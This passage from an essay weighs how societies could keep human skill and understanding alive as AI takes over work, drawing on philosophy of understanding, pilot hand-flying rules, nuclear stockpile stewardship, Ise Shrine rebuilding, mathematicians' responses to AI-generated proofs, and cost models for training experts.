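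A machine could also work well for the few people who controlled it. It might teach anyone who asked, but its owners would decide what it taught. Historians and economists who had learned their subjects elsewhere could recognise what the lessons left out, even if they could not change them.

If a company or government withdrew the machine, people would lose both the medical work it did and the teaching it could provide. They would most want to relearn medicine just when the machine that was supposed to teach them was gone.

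A willing teacher is also a problem if nobody can judge the teaching. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, imagines coming home to find his house in ashes. The fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire, and he sees how it could have. If the chief had mistakenly blamed a cigarette, Grimm would have believed him just as readily. People who relearned a whole science from a machine, after the last human expert had died, would be in this position on almost every question. Geometry is one of the few subjects in which a beginner can check much of the teaching with simple drawings. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated slave boy how to double the area of a square. The boy suggests doubling the sides, and then sees from a drawing that this makes the square four times as big.

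A defender of the argument can reply that none of these situations would last. If machines become perfectly reliable within ten years, most experts who trained before then will still be working, and nobody has to make a special effort to preserve what they know. This may be right, but in the earlier example of a trade that stopped training people, the deadline for starting again came after about 20 years. Preservation is therefore worth some effort if the period of imperfect machines could last longer than that, or if people can't tell when it has ended. They may well be unable to tell, because a machine that is always right looks the same as one whose few errors nobody can detect.

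### How many people would need to know what?

People who want to preserve knowledge for practical reasons may have very different amounts of it in mind.

| Reason | Who has to know something | What they have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance against failure | A few thousand specialists in each essential trade | How to do the work unaided |
| Informed consent to major decisions | Most adults, with some independent experts | What could go wrong, who gains and loses, and what the alternatives are |
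| Asking good questions | Anyone who sets goals for machines | Enough of the work to find out what they want |
| Keeping options open for later generations | Some teachers and learners in every generation | Hard to say, because nobody knows what later generations will want |

Insurance is probably the cheapest of these. A country with 30 million workers that kept 3,000 specialists in each of 50 trades would need 150,000 people, or 0.5% of its workforce. If they would otherwise have done average jobs, this would cost roughly 0.5% of the country's output. If a long failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the specialists would then save half a year's output, the expected benefit is also 0.5% a year. These figures are invented, but they show that insurance can cover its cost even if a long failure is unlikely. The cost would also fall as machines took over. Once machines did nearly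 everything, having 150,000 people practise would take up their time but reduce output very little.

Consent requires less knowledge, but from far more people. A patient who agrees to an operation doesn't have to be a surgeon, but she should know what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong. Similarly, if a machine proposed to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, voters wouldn't have to understand the chemistry, but they ought to know that much of the warming would come back quickly if the spraying stopped. They would also want somebody independent to tell them if the machine had left out a fact like this.

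If machines speed up events, voters might not have long to learn the background to a big decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, as saying that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If big decisions came that fast, voters would need to know most of the background already.

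Asking good questions is harder to delegate than it sounds. In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, Matuschak separates tasks with a right answer, such as translating a program into another language, from tasks like designing software or planning a city. He expects that people may no longer have to understand a program to supervise its translation. With a city plan, people often discover what they want only by working on it. But a good architect can learn a lot about what a client wants even if the client knows nothing about architecture, and a superintelligence should be better at this than any architect. People probably need some knowledge to work out what they want, but much less than an expert has.

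Matuschak also asks whether a small "preserve" of knowledge would be enough to keep people's judgement and independence. He suggests the Great Books, a traditional list of Western classics, but doubts they would be enough, because readers who knew nothing else would have given up their say in technical matters. If he is right, a good general education would have to include a fair amount of science.

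### Option value for later generations

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose it seems 80% likely that people in 2100 will be happy to leave medicine to machines, and 20% likely that they will want it back. Keeping human medicine alive until then costs 10 units, and having it would be worth 60 units to people who wanted it. The expected benefit is 20% of 60, or 12, which is more than the cost, so human medicine is worth keeping even though it will probably turn out to be unnecessary. If people become sure before 2100 that they don't want it, they can stop and save the rest of the cost. But if they let the skills die out, a later generation would have great difficulty recovering them from textbooks alone.

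This reasoning could justify preserving far too many skills. People in 2100 might want to make flint tools, and nobody thinks that today's children should all learn how. The benefit has to be large and the skill hard to recover, which is more plausible for surgery, or for running a court, than for most crafts. Today's learners would also have to work to preserve an option that only their descendants could use. People do make sacrifices for their descendants, as when they preserve forests, but preserving surgery would require some people to spend ten years in medical training.

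Option value also depends on who holds the knowledge. If a reliable machine could teach people medicine again within a year whenever they asked, keeping human doctors would add almost nothing to people's options. This case for keeping them rests on doubting that the machine would be reliable or that people could learn from it fast enough.

### Is understanding good in itself?

Suppose the machines never fail, nobody misuses them and every later generation is happy with them. All the practical reasons for keeping human knowledge would then disappear, but people might still want to understand things. Philosophers since Plato have asked why knowing is better than just being right. Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to the Greek city of Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way.

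The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who says a good cup of coffee isn't worth more just because a reliable machine made it. She uses the example to argue against theories that define knowledge as true belief from a reliable source. But if true beliefs are like coffee in this way, it also shouldn't matter whether people get them from years of study or from a superintelligence.

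One reply is that people sometimes value a thing for its history. They value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than an exact copy. Perhaps a truth that a person worked out is likewise worth more than the same truth from a machine. Zagzebski, Jonathan Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard have given more specific reasons to think that understanding is worth more than merely knowing that something is true.

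Zagzebski argues that understanding, unlike knowledge, is transparent, meaning that a person who understands something can tell from the inside that she does. The philosopher J. D. Trout objects that this sense of understanding can be mistaken, since people once felt they could see how black bile caused melancholy. Grimm's compromise is that a person can see how her own picture of the world fits together, but not whether the world matches it. Somebody who learned everything from a machine would therefore have to trust the machine that her picture was accurate.

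Kvanvig thinks people seek the moment when they see how the parts of a subject fit together, because it settles their curiosity and lets them stop asking. Grimm replies that astrologers have such moments too. He argues that people want to make sense of the world as it really is, so a satisfying story shouldn't end the inquiry. This objection is more serious for a superintelligence, which could presumably produce satisfying stories about anything.

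Pritchard's reason is that understanding is always an achievement. A visitor to Chicago who asks a local the way to a skyscraper ends up knowing where it is, but the local deserves most of the credit. Pritchard thinks understanding can't be passed on this way, because the learner has to do some of the work. In Grimm's fire example, the chief gets credit for the story being true, but Grimm gets credit for grasping it. With a very good teacher, even the credit for grasping may belong mostly to the teacher, as when Socrates leads the slave boy through a proof step by step. A superintelligent tutor would be a far better teacher than Socrates, so on Pritchard's account its pupils might achieve little.

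Grimm's own suggestion, that understanding is good because the mind comes to reflect how the world works, fares better. A student who has memorised that force equals mass times acceleration knows a true sentence. If she also sees that doubling the mass halves the acceleration for the same force, her mind reflects how the world works, whether or not she discovered the law and however much help she had. But Grimm admits there is more reason to doubt that people value understanding in this way than that they value it for predicting and controlling things, which machines would do instead. Even if he is right about why understanding is good, we couldn't work out from that how many years of study it is worth.

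### Achievement when a button would do

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka has tried to say how much different pieces of knowledge are worth, at least relative to one another. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, each item of knowledge has one unit of value, plus one more for every item it helps to explain. Suppose a law explains two principles, and each principle explains two facts:

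- the law is worth 1 + 6 = 7
- the two principles are worth 1 + 2 = 3 each
- the four facts are worth 1 each

The total is 17, while seven unrelated facts would be worth 7. Hurka calls the numbers artificial, but they illustrate why a list of correct answers from a machine could be worth less than a smaller body of science that somebody understands. On this view, a person's knowledge keeps its full value even when a machine knows more.

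Hurka treats achievement in the same way, with goals and the means to them in place of laws and facts, but here machines do make a difference. He thinks freeing a nation from oppression is a greater achievement than winning an equally difficult chess tournament, because it produces something good. If people could cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still go through all the steps doctors go through today, but they would lose the extra value of actually curing somebody.

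People who do by hand what machines could do for them would be playing a game, by the definition Hurka takes from Bernard Suits, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In Suits's imagined utopia, a man builds houses by carpentry although he could order them by telepathy. Hurka thinks such difficult games are good in themselves, though less good than the same effort with a useful result. Tasioulas replies in their joint paper that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. If so, people who enjoyed carpentry they didn't need to do would lose less than Hurka thinks.

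Mathematicians may be well prepared for machines to take over research. In a 2026 essay in Boston Review, a number theorist recalls Stefaan Vaes telling the Queen of Belgium that people become mathematicians "because we like it". A vaccine researcher who chose her job to save lives would lose more. But if she kept up her skills in case the machines failed, her practice would make other people safer, so it would not be a game in Suits's sense. Keeping skills as insurance could give some people back the kind of purpose that the machines had taken away.

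In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers a world where human effort isn't needed for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the same name, Bostrom sees the loss of paid work as a fairly shallow problem, which a good culture of leisure could solve. He thinks the deeper problem is that people's efforts to improve themselves would be redundant too, because tiny robots could exercise their bodies while they slept and AI could edit new knowledge straight into their brains.

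If that last technology worked, nobody would need to practise skills to preserve them, as long as a trustworthy machine could restore them. Bostrom told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that the technology would have to read a person's synapses, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging the person's memories or personality. He thinks this is a task for a mature superintelligence, and that until then the best method is still to read, think and talk.

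Bostrom is optimistic about life in such a world. He thinks AI could set people challenges worth meeting, which he calls artificial purpose, and that their lives could be full of pleasure and beauty. He accepts that these lives would lack some meaning under Thaddeus Metz's leading theory, because people would no longer produce anything of value. But he thinks people could also find meaning by loving and appreciating what is good. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never says how to weigh the pleasure against the missing meaning.

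Appreciation also takes knowledge. Matuschak notes that an impressive jazz performance can sound like confusing noise to a novice, while an experienced musician enjoys how it departs from what she expected. If appreciating good things gives people's lives meaning in Bostrom's utopia, they will have a reason to keep learning there.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is the best available test of whether people keep up a difficult skill after machines surpass them. People have kept playing it for almost 30 years since then. In 2022 Chess.com, the most popular chess website, announced that it had 100 million registered members. Many of those accounts must be inactive, but clearly millions of people still want to play. They also watch Magnus Carlsen play, although a chess program running on a phone could beat him.

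Chess survived partly because players still compete without computer help. In correspondence chess, where opponents take days over each move and may use computers, nearly all top games now end in draws. Ordinary tournaments can ban computers because nobody else needs the players' moves to be good. But a hospital that banned a better diagnostic system so that its doctors could enjoy their work would harm its patients.

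A child can also learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and enjoy it at once, while a chemist has to study for years before doing anything original. And chess is one of the most popular games in the world, so it is a poor guide to fields such as sewage treatment, which people are unlikely to take up for fun. The Boston Review essay criticises the argument that AI will solve mathematics because it solved Go and mathematics is also a game. That argument fails because what is true of one game may not be true of another. For the same reason, the survival of chess doesn't show that human mathematics will survive.

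### The case for letting skills go

People have always dropped skills they no longer needed. Engineers stopped using slide rules in the 1970s, and hardly any of them would want to go back. They spent the time they saved on other things, including harder engineering. Some losses turn out to be mistakes, but people can often correct them. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in 2006 and brought the training back within a decade, partly because it feared that enemies could interfere with GPS. Merchant officers had never stopped learning the subject, which helped the Navy restore the training.

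Study also takes time from other good things. Somebody who spends ten years training for work that a machine does better has used a quarter of a forty-year career, time she could have spent with her children or learning the cello. Hurka (2019) himself lists pleasure and love alongside achievement and understanding as things that make a life good, so his theory gives no reason to sacrifice everything else to study. If 150,000 people in each generation trained for ten years, they would spend 1.5 million years in total, and most of them would never have to use what they learned.

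It would be wrong to force people to acquire knowledge for the sake of the species. Even Hurka, who thinks governments should promote knowledge because it is good in itself, defends only gentle methods such as subsidies. Moore (2024) reports that Hurka rejected coercion for this purpose in his Uehiro lectures at Oxford. Hurka also wants governments to add up the value of everyone's knowledge, so that modest learning by millions of people could be worth more than great learning by a few. That supports good schools and public libraries rather than pressing a gifted child into virology.

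Children are a difficult case because nearly every country already makes them go to school. The usual justification is that they will need what they learn, and machines would weaken that justification. It would probably still be strong enough for teaching them to read, reason about evidence and understand how their government works, since they will one day have to consent to decisions about their own lives. Forcing them to learn a trade as a backup for machines would be much harder to justify.

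A country that relied on volunteers would get plenty of chess players and probably enough number theorists. But it might get very few people who wanted to practise restarting a power grid, and it would need them most if the machines stopped.

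## What would keep skill and understanding alive?

Some organisations already pay people to keep up skills they rarely use. Airlines, the American nuclear weapons laboratories and a Japanese shrine have done this long enough to give some idea of what works.

### Flying by hand

Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, so pilots get little practice flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. Since 2019 it has also required simulator training in hand-flown departures and arrivals and in recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose lift. Airlines pay for this training and recover the money through fares. Examiners test each pilot in a simulator, usually once or twice a year, and a pilot who fails can't carry passengers until she has retrained and passed.

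The evidence that this works is mixed. The gap between short-haul and long-haul pilots suggests that regular practice preserves the skill. But in 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA couldn't tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, so nobody could say whether the 2013 advice had changed anything. Pilots may also do better in tests than they would in a real emergency. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots problems such as an engine failure on take-off. The pilots coped well when the problems came up as they had in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise.

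### Weapons designers without weapons tests

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then its Stockpile Stewardship Program has paid scientists to study and maintain the existing warheads using experiments and computer models, which also keeps the scientists in practice. In 2024 Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration about $19 billion for weapons work, though that also covered factories and new warheads.

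The scientists can't check their judgement by exploding a warhead, so the programme requires them to check one another's work. Every year the heads of three laboratories must tell the government in writing whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing. They must appoint teams to look for faults in their assessments, and the two laboratories that design warheads review each other's work. A 2015 law also requires the NNSA to give younger staff practice in the whole process of developing a weapon, so that older colleagues can pass on what they know.

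The laboratory heads have always concluded that the country doesn't need to test its nuclear weapons, but they are judging their own staff's work, which weakens the evidence. Having two design laboratories helps because each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. But the programme protected only the work that somebody paid for. The NNSA kept its designers employed while it lost most of the people who knew how to make Fogbank.

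### Rebuilding a shrine every 20 years

Every 20 years, carpenters rebuild the main buildings of Ise Shrine, Japan's most important Shinto shrine, on an empty plot beside the old ones. The first rebuilding was in 690 and the 62nd was in 2013. Other craftspeople remake more than 1,500 treasures, including swords and textiles. The government used to pay, but since the Second World War the shrine has relied on its own funds and donations. The 2013 rebuilding cost about 55 billion yen, then roughly $550 million.

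The interval suits teaching, because a carpenter can help as an apprentice in his twenties, lead a team in his forties and advise in his sixties. Nobody knows whether the founders intended this, and thatched roofs and wooden posts in wet ground need replacing every few decades anyway. The carpenters prove their competence by constructing a building their seniors accept.

The tradition began 1,300 years ago, but it was interrupted during the civil wars of the 15th and 16th centuries, when nobody rebuilt the inner shrine for more than 120 years. Historians think some details of the design have changed. Carpenters were able to start again in 1585 partly because others had kept building in wood all over Japan. If machines took over most skilled work, the few remaining human surgeons or engineers might have no people in related trades to learn from.

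### Practice and examinations without AI

The shrine can let people build by hand even if a machine would do it better, but a hospital has to consider its patients. Some work has an easy solution. For every tenth scan, a radiologist could write down her own reading before seeing the machine's. The patient would still get the machine's reading, and the radiologist would find out right away what she had missed.

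Surgeons can't do this, because nobody can have the same operation twice. They can practise on simulators, but at some point a trainee has to operate on a person, perhaps with a machine ready to take over. That patient would have to accept a slightly greater risk for the sake of other people.

In *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026), three German mathematicians say that people must not delegate everything to AI. They also oppose blanket bans, which they think would lead people to hide their use of it. That concern seems right, since many people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot used AI after being told not to. A supervised hour without AI is easier to enforce than a rule that covers the whole week.

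Examiners also need to ask the right questions. At a Stanford symposium, Terence Tao said the measure of a proof should be "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). That test needs an audience that knows enough to ask questions, so it can't work in a subject with only one expert left.

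AI tutors that withhold answers cost less than examiners and can teach many more people. In the Turkish experiment, a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot. But a student who finds the hints annoying can open another program. The study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 asks questions instead of just answering them, and users can switch it off. These tutors will therefore work best for students who want to learn, or who know they will have to take an exam without AI.

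### Jobs for beginners and reasons for decisions

Beginners also need jobs in which to practise, and subsidies could help fund them. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, pays hospitals well over $10 billion a year towards training junior doctors. A similar subsidy in other fields would help novices who can't afford to pay an expert to train them, which is the problem in Ide's model. It would also make firms less likely to wait for a competitor to do the training.

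A subsidy can easily go to the wrong people. In 2017 Britain introduced a levy on large employers. In England, they could get the money back by spending it on apprenticeships. The number of new apprentices in England fell by about a quarter in a year, and many employers used the money to train existing staff, including managers. A scheme meant to protect junior jobs should therefore pay only for new recruits, and only if they do a good share of the difficult work themselves.

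Organisations can also preserve their institutional memory by recording why they made decisions. Many software teams already write a page about each major choice, covering the problem, the options they rejected and what they expected to happen. An official who accepts a pension reform proposed by a machine could do the same, and add what result would show she was wrong. She should write it herself, because a machine's version might be clear but have little to do with why she agreed.

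These pages may go unread for years, so an organisation needs to test whether they are useful. It could ask a new employee to work out from the files why an odd-looking rule exists. At the vaccine factory, for example, she should be able to find out why the staff filter twice and what they would have to check before stopping.

### What mathematicians have asked for

In June 2026 a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It makes separate recommendations to four groups:

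- Mathematicians should disclose the tools they use, credit earlier work and take full responsibility for their results. They should consider working without AI even if this delays a result.
- Professional bodies and funders should insist on peer review and support research laboratories that are independent of industry. They might also require a human description of the central arguments in an AI proof.
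- Governments should regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing and consult experts instead of relying on press releases.
- AI companies that work with mathematicians should meet the same standards as academics, and let employees speak openly about company policy.

Requiring a human description of each AI proof would probably do the most for understanding, because somebody would have to make sense of the proof before publishing it. It would also help journal editors, who were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Alper and colleagues warn that AI often harms students and early-career mathematicians most, but none of their recommendations deals with training or hiring them.

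Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) partly fills this gap. The 32 mathematicians who met there in October said universities and funders must prioritize training and funding young researchers. They also want departments to change what they reward, and publishers to make more room for exposition. They admit this could temporarily mean more work for existing staff.

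The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. Members are unpaid, and the group has no power over any company. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says members can criticise OpenAI publicly as long as they respect confidentiality.

The group published its advice on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered its request for comments. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. It then says what they should do with any results they have. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, she should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody does, the company should:

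- find and credit earlier work that contains the same ideas
- use a model to rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls
- publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, and the time and cost
- formalise the proof if possible, and preferably link the text to the code
- say how it chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve
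- help to pay for people to understand the result

The last item comes with the condition that existing non-profit organisations distribute the money, because AI companies shouldn't decide which work to support. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, mentions grants and conferences as ways to spend it.

### What OpenAI has promised and done

OpenAI took some of this advice when it released its 722 manuscripts a week later. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company disclosed the computing it used and the number of problems it attempted. OpenAI also said it would improve the citations and writing in future releases. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository while it looked for alternatives run by mathematicians. The Free Press Journal reports that it summarised the model's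 reasoning for only ten of the 372 families of results.

OpenAI also promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore* (2026) reports that on 15 October it committed $5 million to a $15 million programme run by the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. Anthropic committed the same amount, partly in computing and access to Claude. The foundation will award the money, as AGMAI recommended. At that stage the programme consisted of pledged money and a call for proposals, so it is too early to judge whether it has helped anyone understand a proof.

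At an illustrative $150,000 a year for each expert, the 93 expert-years it might take to digest the October release would cost about $14 million, nearly all of the programme's $15 million. Part of that $15 million is computing, so not all of it can pay for experts' time. If AI help cut the time to one week per family, the cost would fall to about $1 million.

The 752 members of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this*. In a statement on the October release, AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

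The association has a point, because AGMAI had asked companies not to do this kind of work at all. But the proofs now exist, and if mathematicians refuse to read them, people will understand even less of the machines' results. Other mathematicians can still choose to work without AI. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, avoids it in his own research and tries not to read text it has written, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. Mathematics probably needs both people like him, to keep up unaided research, and people willing to read machine proofs.

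### Choosing what to keep first

No country could afford to do all this for every skill. A country could set priorities by comparing how much harm the lack of a skill would cause, and how soon, with how long people would need to relearn it. If they could relearn it before much harm was done, good records and a few teachers might be enough. If not, some people would already have to be able to do the work. The more tacit a skill is, the more the country should spend on practice rather than on documents.

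The estimates below are rough, and assume that people still have good records.

| Ability | How long people could wait | Time to relearn | How much is tacit | What to keep first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment | Days | Weeks for basic disinfection, a year or two to run a large plant well | Some, mostly about the particular plant | Trained operators at each plant, with printed instructions |
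| Surgery | Hours in an emergency | Ten years or more | A great deal | Surgeons who regularly do emergency operations |
| Chip manufacture | A few years | Probably ten years or more | A great deal, spread across many companies | A working production line for simple chips |
| A branch of pure mathematics | Indefinitely, for most purposes | Years, perhaps decades | A moderate amount | A few researchers who also teach |

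Water treatment should come first. It isn't very hard to learn, but a city would run out of safe water long before new operators finished training. Emergency surgery comes next, because it takes so long to learn. Cosmetic surgery is much less urgent, although its surgeons have some of the same skills and could help teach emergency surgery.

Chipmaking is harder to preserve, because people can't practise it without an enormously expensive factory. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, began building a plant in Arizona in 2021 and brought in hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan, but the plant didn't reach volume production until late 2024. A country without such experts would take far longer. Keeping a human team making older, simpler chips would be cheaper and give people a starting point.

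Pure mathematics is the lowest priority if the aim is to prevent harm. But a dozen mathematicians cost perhaps $2 million a year, while an advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion to build. A country that valued understanding for its own sake, or wanted to keep options open for later generations, could easily pay mathematicians in several branches as well as its water engineers.

### Thirty experts and fifteen trainees

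Suppose a country decides to keep 30 experts in some field, with careers of 30 years and an even spread of ages. One of them retires each year, so it needs one new expert a year. If training takes ten years and half of the entrants leave after five, two people have to start every year. At any time there are:

- 2 × 5 = 10 people in their first five years of training
- 1 × 5 = 5 people in their last five years

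The country therefore has to support 15 trainees as well as 30 experts. If an expert costs $150,000 a year and a trainee $70,000, the total is about $5.6 million a year, with less than a fifth going to trainees.

The number of trainees needed depends heavily on how many leave. If three-quarters dropped out after five years, perhaps because they saw little point in learning what a machine could do, four people would have to start each year and 25 would be in training at any time. Even if enough trainees finish on average, some years' groups may produce no expert. If two people start each year and each has an even chance of leaving, both will leave in about one group out of four.

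A manager who needed to save money would be tempted to stop recruiting, because nobody would notice for a long time. If recruitment stopped for five years, the country would still have 30 experts ten years after the cut began, as earlier trainees would have kept qualifying until then. The number would fall to 25 over the next five years, but by then the manager would probably have another job.

### Who would keep paying?

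Besides requiring salaries, keeping human surgeons in practice could harm patients. If 30 surgeons each did 200 operations a year to stay in practice, and complications were one percentage point more common than when a machine operates, 60 more patients a year would suffer a complication. A country could reduce this harm by having machines supervise, or by giving the surgeons simpler operations, though they would then get less practice at the difficult ones.

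A hospital that trained human surgeons would also have higher costs than a rival that didn't, and might lose patients to it. Regulation can solve much of this problem. Every American airline has to test its pilots, so none can gain an advantage by dropping the tests. A government could likewise require all hospitals to train surgeons, or tax all of them to fund training at the ones that do.

This is harder between countries, since no regulator covers them all. In a worldwide failure, a country could not count on borrowing its neighbour's engineers, because the neighbour would need them at home. Sharing makes more sense for chip-making or mathematics, where people could wait for help, than for water treatment.

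### Certificates without skill

Even a well-funded programme could teach people little more than how to pass tests. In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure got into the water supply of Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,000 fell ill. The two men who ran the waterworks had operators' certificates, but got them through a scheme that excused experienced staff from the examination. A public inquiry found that they had added too little chlorine for years and had written false readings in the logs. They didn't understand the danger, and had often drunk the untreated water themselves.

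The town had certified operators and plenty of records. If a machine had been treating the water properly, the operators' ignorance might have stayed hidden until the machine failed. Fallback exercises could also hide ignorance, because the staff, their managers and the officials who paid for the programme would all want the staff to pass.

Exercises in working without AI should be hard to prepare for and hard to fake. A water company could let an outside inspector disconnect its AI system one night a year without warning the operators. The operators would have to keep the water safe by hand while a separate laboratory tested samples and the inspector stood ready to reconnect the system. If everybody passed year after year, the inspector could try a less familiar fault. Operators who failed should get more training and keep their jobs; otherwise their colleagues would have a good reason to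 help them cheat.
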